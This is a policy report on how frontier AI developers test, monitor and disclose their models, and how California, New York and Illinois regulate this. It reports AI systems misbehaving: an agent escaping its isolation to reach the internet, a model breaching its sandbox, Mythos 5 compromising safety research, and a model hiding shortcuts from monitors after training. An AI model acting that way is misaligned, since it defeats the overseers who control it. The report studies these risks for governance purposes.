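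Risk rises sharply when OpenAI's staff start using a model, because it leaves isolation and gains access to the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure. Before that, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits. It also replays records of real work from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. Other tests check how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. Staff get the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as the public, and OpenAI monitors all of the frontier models' output at this stage.

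Before release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and goes back over the alerts raised while staff were using the model. Those alerts are useful because they come from ordinary work, which gives the model fewer signs that it might be in a test.

Everyone who decides whether a model may advance works for OpenAI or sits on its board. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Staff can propose disclosing any incident publicly, and the advisory group settles disagreements about whether to do so.

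### Safety cases and the September pause

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

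A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet, citing as evidence that skilled attackers tried to get out and failed. OpenAI tests its isolation this way, using its own strongest models as the attackers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found weaknesses. But the run is meant to produce a model stronger than those attackers. The safety case therefore needs a margin for the difference, and nobody has a good way to measure how large that margin should be.

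An incident on September 20 showed how isolation and monitoring work together. A research agent doing a training task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later, much longer than the 30 minutes it had set in August for clearing an alert. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

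During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research jobs, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the system itself fails. On September 20, however, most of the delay came before that decision, after a person had already begun to investigate. OpenAI avoids this delay for one kind of alert by automatically stopping a job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For more ambiguous behaviour, a person presumably still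 has to decide whether to intervene.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more capable). Delaying this use is sensible because it is the one in which a misbehaving model could most directly affect its successors.

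A fixed wait has a weakness, since the time needed for testing varies. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing should give a company enough time to meet a safety bar. By that standard, 14 days is too long for a model that is plainly no riskier than the last one and too short for one that behaves unexpectedly. But a company in a hurry can't shorten a fixed period by deciding early that the model has passed.

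### What California and New York require

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review whether its safeguards are adequate as part of any decision to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

The statute doesn't define "extensively". A thousand employees asking a model for help with emails might count, and so might one researcher who leaves a thousand agents working overnight. The second seems much riskier, but a company that counted only staff with access could miss it.

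The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text on internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan that a company describes and must then follow.

Anthropic released major models so often in 2026 that a quarterly summary could arrive after a newer model has replaced the one it covers. Delaney and colleagues recommend that the company instead write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

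OpenAI reads its duties fairly narrowly. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The framework's risk process covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones, with respect to risks from a model circumventing oversight. SB 53's clause on internal use gives that risk as one example of what a company must manage. An employee using an internal model to plan an attack would also be a risk from internal use, and would fit the statute's wording better than OpenAI's.

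### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is unsettled. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the provisions on each side and treats the question as open.

The argument for coverage begins with Article 2(1), which defines who is subject to the Act. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems and, in some cases, where a system's output is used in the EU. A company whose engineers in Paris work with an unreleased coding agent could fall under one of these provisions.

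However, they concern AI systems, meaning finished tools built around a model. The Act's duties to test for systemic risk fall on providers of general-purpose models and apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. It isn't clear that a company has done this if it gives the model only to its own staff.

Those who think the Act covers internal use can answer with Recital 97. It exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption would be unnecessary if the Act never covered internal use. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

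Opponents can point to two exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. On a broad reading, both exclusions cover a model that does only AI research inside a laboratory.

The scope of the exclusions depends on how a few words are read. The "sole purpose" condition is hard to meet if the company also uses the model to review its production code or plans to sell it later. It is also debatable whether commercial work on the next product is "scientific" research. Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a system is put into service, so whether it covers daily use by staff depends on whether that use already counts as putting the system into service.

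The Code of Practice suggests that the Act covers internal use. It defines use to include a signatory's own use of its models, treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and calls for signatories to report how they use a model to develop other models. But companies sign the Code voluntarily, and it can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover.

The case that the EU duties apply seems good for a model that the company will later sell in the EU, since the duties will apply to it anyway and the provider must assess the risks of its development. The case looks much weaker for a model that a company uses only in California and never sells. But if that model writes the training data for a product on the EU market, a regulator could argue that it is essential to that product and so falls outside the exemption in Recital 97.

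### What an internal-use report should contain

Because the laws leave the contents of these reports so open, two groups of researchers have proposed what to include. Delaney and colleagues organise a report around means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. Means are the abilities a model could use to misbehave, especially in AI research and in hiding its reasoning. Evidence about motive comes from tests that tempt the model to misbehave and from logs of real incidents. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how well the company monitors it. The report also covers employees' means, motive and opportunity, using evidence that includes security vetting, violations and the number of people with each level of access.

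*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups disclosures into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Its definition of internal deployment includes models already on sale if the company uses them for sensitive internal work, such as training or testing other models. Delaney and colleagues count a released model only if staff have a version with more ability, more access or fewer filters. The broader definition is probably better for detecting sabotage, because a public model with access to the training code can do as much damage there as an equally capable secret one.

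| Topic | What the two papers ask for | Examples of what companies have published |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks; how internal models differ from public ones | Anthropic gave detailed results for Mythos Preview and reported that staff felt about four times as productive with it |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | OpenAI said its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug a training run; Anthropic said staff used Mythos Preview widely late in its development |
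| Safeguards | What monitoring exists and how hard the company has tried to defeat it | OpenAI described its isolation, monitoring and halt system in 2026 |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses are forbidden, and who responds to incidents | OpenAI named the internal group and board committee that oversee decisions |
| Employees | Vetting, access levels and security violations | Delaney and colleagues recommend going beyond current industry practice |

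The published examples on usage are the least informative. A regulator who reads that staff used a model "widely" can't tell whether it ran for ten minutes or ten days before someone checked its work. Anthropic's risk reports come closest to what Delaney and colleagues want. Many of the group's recommendations follow assessments that leading developers have already published in such reports. System cards have less room for the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long, and its section on internal deployment takes up less than a page.

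Companies have some good reasons for withholding details. If a company published the share of computing power it devotes to internal research, competitors could infer that a new model is coming. An attacker or a misaligned model could use a full description of the monitoring to avoid detection. Both papers therefore recommend publishing a summary and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. Delaney and colleagues want nearly everything about insider threats in a confidential annex.

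Outsiders with that kind of access can find problems the company has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

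## What do developers publish about their testing?

Most outsiders don't get access like Rein's and have to judge a company's testing from its documents. The safety framework is the company's plan, written before it knows how a given model will score. The system card, or model card, gives the results for one model and usually comes out with it. California requires a "transparency report" at release and accepts a system card that contains the same information. Some companies also publish longer documents, such as Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind puts the full results for a model in a safety report and summarises them in the model card. Regulators also receive documents that the public doesn't see, such as the summaries that large developers send to California of the risks from internal use.

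The people who approve a release work from different documents than the public sees. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff compile a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the company publishes a separate system card.

### What a reader can learn from a system card

A typical card names the tests and gives the scores. It is often much harder to find out how much effort the testers put into drawing out the model's abilities, or how close the model came to a threshold.

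*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, 2025). Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were partly met by at least one card, and no card met the other seven. None of the cards included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or an explanation of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

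Small omissions can change how readers interpret a score. In OpenAI's card, o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, the same as the older o1, which suggests that the newer model was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one answer from several. When SecureBio ran both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's card did name the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this wasn't concealment. Readers still couldn't tell that the multiple-choice version might have been too easy to show a difference between the models.

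Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology questions, so that comparison favors the model. Anthropic's card included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question to show whether the test required planning or only recalling facts.

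These cards date from spring 2025, and some later reports cover more. But Anthropic still hadn't said what result would change its conclusion, as Mowshowitz complained about Mythos 5.2. Readers also can't tell from a card which tests a company ran but left out, unless the company published a list of its tests beforehand.

System cards include bad results, but readers may have to look for them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, points to a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published the finding, but under a headline the reviewers considered reassuring. The reviewers also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because Anthropic had used its own test software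 or settings that customers can't use. They found similar problems in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and thought Anthropic's gave more information on some points.

Even a complete card describes the model only as it was when tested. Afterwards the company can change the filters, the standing instructions or the model itself while keeping the product's name. DeepSeek, for example, served several successive versions of its underlying model under the name "deepseek-chat". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) covers nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the safety document.

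### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider", which doesn't commit the company to anything.

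Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and nobody knows how much each criterion reduces risk, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how safe it is compared with, for example, an airline. A more useful number is 54%, the score for an imaginary framework that combines the best existing text on every criterion, because it shows that companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

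Some gaps were common to nearly all the frameworks:

- No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.
- All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

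Companies also revise their frameworks, and they don't always make the changes easy to see. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions and compared the changes with each company's explanation of them. Companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and left out 30% altogether. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce these clearly than they were to announce improvements clearly.

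An AI system did the first round of coding. Zhu, who had designed the rules, reviewed the doubtful cases without a second human coder, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. When the review changed how a revision counted, though, it usually made the company look more open. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up copy with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The copy shows every edit but does not identify which ones matter. xAI had published no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu examined.

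### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to June 3, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

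| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Index: overall | Index: risk assessment | Index: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | F | D- | D |

Of the four other companies in the index, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- overall, while DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development.

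Some of the indicators have little to do with how well a company tests, such as whether it answered the institute's questionnaire or endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The risk assessment grade is more relevant because it covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, trials with people and outside testing.

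Neither study can show whether a company did what it wrote. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that scores will be too low for a company with careful staff but a vague framework, and too high for one that ignores its detailed framework. A framework can also earn credit for a threshold that is far too high to catch anything. The scores are most useful for finding out what a company has left itself free to do.

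### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. At the Seoul summit the year before, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. On April 2 Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published a card, according to Fortune (2025). The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke the company's promises.

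Google published a short model card in mid-April, which one AI governance expert called "meager". Google told Fortune that it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". The expert objected that versions adapted for uses such as coding can behave very differently from the original model. The more detailed report that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated June 27, about three months after people began using the model.

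Critics made similar complaints about Meta's model card for Llama 4, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. The company said it had run internal evaluations but didn't publish them, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the release. By then it had also finished its safety framework, which dropped the specific capability thresholds in the draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

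Google and xAI may well have tested Gemini and Grok before release, as they claimed. But a report that comes out weeks late can't help customers decide whether to adopt the model when it launches, and outside experts lose the chance to spot mistakes before millions of people are using it.

Both companies now publish more. Google made Gemini 4 Argon available to everyone on October 13, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and the model's card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has the same date. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation, outside testing, and whether the model noticed tests or deliberately underperformed in them. Google also disclosed a mistake, which other developers can learn more from than another high score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally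 penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often but took more of them without mentioning them.

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises a detailed card for each frontier model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyber and manipulation, and the later card for Grok 4.6 specifies that the results are for the final deployed version unless otherwise stated. That answers a common complaint about testing one version and releasing another, though outsiders still have to take xAI's word for it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found no data from xAI on how well its models can do AI research.

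### What companies should be allowed to leave out

Companies have legitimate reasons to redact what they publish. A full transcript of a biology test might contain instructions that the safeguards are meant to withhold, and a detailed account of elicitation could give competitors useful techniques. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may be trained on them. California's SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, among other reasons, but the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

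However, these reasons don't explain most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how human experts scored or how many times the testers ran a test. A company can publish one example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done. Companies may avoid stating in advance what result would change their conclusion because doing so would limit what they could conclude later, but that doesn't justify keeping it secret.

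Fuller reports take staff time, but Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could save work when reporting on internal use by publishing redacted versions of the reports they must already prepare for regulators. They also think companies have little incentive to mislead in such reports. That seems more plausible for false statements than for omissions, which are much harder to catch.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a company leave out truly sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then publicly attests to what it saw. This works only if the independent party is free to report bad news. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as a precedent, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and METR could publish without their approval. METR and Redwood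 Research, in a separate investigation of OpenAI, also explained how much the redactions mattered, so readers could judge whether the missing material might have changed the conclusions.

Some companies may refuse to take part unless they can withdraw before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this option would let a developer suppress an unfavourable report entirely. Readers can see when a paragraph has been blacked out, but they may never learn that a cancelled report existed.

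## What do US state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois all require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about it. None of these laws specifies a test that a model must take or a score that would block its release. Earlier bills in California and New York would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York replaced its bill with a law that has no such ban.

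### What a developer must publish in California

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the core of SB 53. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten things:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
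- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
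- managing catastrophic risk from internal use

The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risk. A company could presumably cover the subject by writing that it hires outside testers only when it sees a need.

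The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This should make it harder for companies to weaken commitments quietly, as Zhu found they often did. But the statute doesn't specify which version binds the company during those 30 days, or who decides whether a change is material.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to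 follow its framework.

The deadline is probably the most useful part. If Google released a model above the computing threshold today and published its model card weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would break the law. The requirements for what companies must publish are weaker, because a "summary" of results can leave out how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities or how human experts scored. The law therefore wouldn't fill most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in system cards.

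### How a company's own promises become binding

The framework has legal force because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. Kodama and Chen tell laboratory staff that the commitments in it are legally binding. If a framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model and the company skips that testing once, the state can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous. Critics have accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex.

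SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

Because the exemption requires both, the quality of a test can matter. Suppose a company announces that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and its only evidence is a quiz on which the model refused half the questions. The staff may sincerely believe the claim, but the Attorney General could argue that the quiz was not a reasonable basis for it. A court would then have to decide how weak a test can be before it is unreasonable to rely on it. The company could avoid the problem by claiming less, for example by publishing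 the score without interpreting it.

The penalties in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty section in AGORA's copy doesn't mention them. New York and Illinois also limit their main penalties to large developers.

### Critical safety incidents

Under the law, a critical safety incident occurs when someone dies or is hurt because a person stole, altered or gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, or because the developer lost control of the model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, as long as the way it does so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

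These definitions are so narrow that California's law doesn't require a company to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if no one has been hurt yet. The Assembly committee lists this among the late changes to the bill, which limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm. This seems a poor choice, since the state would most want to know about a theft before the thief uses the model.

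Companies don't have to report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, a company might have to file a report whenever it gave a model a secret task to test whether the model could hide it from a monitor. The companies that tested most for deception would then file the most reports, which might lead them to test less.

The exclusion doesn't cover everything that happens during testing, though. It wouldn't apply to the OpenAI model that found a weakness in its sandbox and posted its results publicly, because that internal evaluation wasn't meant to provoke deception. The episode probably still wasn't a critical safety incident, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model tried to deceive the company.

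A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the Assembly committee, the developer must still file the report with the office. Members of the public can send reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers.

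The public won't see the individual reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Because the law covers perhaps five to eight large companies, the office may struggle to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which company was involved.

### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Article 44-B of the General Business Law. The text published by the New York State Senate covers the same ten subjects, requires almost the same transparency report and lists the same four kinds of incident. However, the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. That gives the state a basis for objecting to a vague framework, but a company could still satisfy the requirement by describing a poor test in detail.

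In New York, companies must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a company that was still investigating might argue that it hadn't discovered one yet.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and three contacts. It must also renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

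The law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to receive these filings and the incident reports. The office can write rules, and it may consider requiring further reports, such as information about what happened after an incident, if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It can accept a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for the state's, but the Legislature would have to pass a new law to require more information from companies.

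In California and New York, only the Attorney General can sue a company for violating its framework. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but New York raises the cap to $3 million for each later one.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, has the same penalties as New York's law and the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. Registration begins on January 1, 2027, and the framework requirement, which covers the same ten subjects, takes effect a year later.

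The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, also starting January 1, 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must be competent to do the work, which includes having experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. The company chooses and pays its auditor but may not make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

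The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and describe the methods and evidence behind the findings. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, but it can't withhold the whole report over unfavorable findings.

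The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means whether it did what its framework promised. A company with an undemanding framework could get a clean audit every year. But the same section of the law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it is hard to judge whether a company's claim that a model is low-risk is misleading without asking how good the tests behind it were. The auditor may therefore have to assess the quality of the tests too. The law doesn't specify how thoroughly the auditor should do this, and no state agency is responsible for writing detailed audit rules.

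### The bills that would have judged the risk

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made companies responsible for the risk itself. The bill, whose text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat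 the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have used or released the model.

To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered whether the company followed its protocol, how good the protocol was, how rigorously the company investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A company whose protocol required only one easy quiz would have had a weak defense, even if it followed that protocol, if its competitors were running laboratory trials.

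New York's legislature passed a similar rule, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law*. It also required companies to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

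| Bill or law | Bans release at unreasonable risk | Requires repeatable test records | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, for violations causing harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | No | No | 15 days | $1 million |
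| RAISE, final version | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Why the bans disappeared

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought regulation should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

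Supporters thought SB 1047 required very little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that assessing risks before release and holding a model back only in extreme cases was the "bare minimum". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied to the governor that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the bill, and describes SB 53 even better, but it omits SB 1047's ban on release. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

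Newsom's objection about large models can't explain what changed, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. His point about evidence is stronger. To enforce a ban on unreasonable risk, a court would have to decide how much risk a model posed and how much was too much, and the tests available in 2024 offered little basis for either judgment. A company might have learned only after a disaster that its precautions were inadequate.

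After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose another approach. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency so that policymakers could learn what companies already knew about their models. It compared the situation with the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations. The new law dropped SB 1047's requirement for repeatable test records, which is odd if the aim was to collect evidence, because those records would have provided more evidence than a summary does.

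Other provisions went in bargaining over SB 53 itself. The Assembly committee attributes these cuts to opponents' concerns:

- Independent audits would have begun in 2030.
- The maximum penalty would have been $10 million.
- The heavier duties would have applied from $100 million in revenue.
- The Attorney General could have changed by regulation which developers the law covered.

Anthropic supported the bill, alongside labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes.

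In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the earlier text, including its ban on release.

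Supporters of the original RAISE bill compared it to basic product safety. Gounardes (2025), its sponsor in the state senate, asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. Carmakers can crash-test a seatbelt against a known standard, but lawmakers had no comparable test to write into RAISE.

A shared text lets companies write one framework for several states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common model as the basis for a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork instead, and Illinois's audit requirement supports their view. The two states that followed California copied most of SB 53 and added something stricter, but neither has restored the ban on release. A federal law could still override all three state laws.

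### How much is a million dollars?

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about ten and a half minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about half an hour. New York's $1,000-a-day fine for failing to register equals less than one second of revenue.

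For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but none of the three laws defines how to count violations. A state might count each skipped test as a separate violation, or each model released without a required test. Ten violations in New York could cost $28 million, or about five hours of revenue for the $50 billion company.

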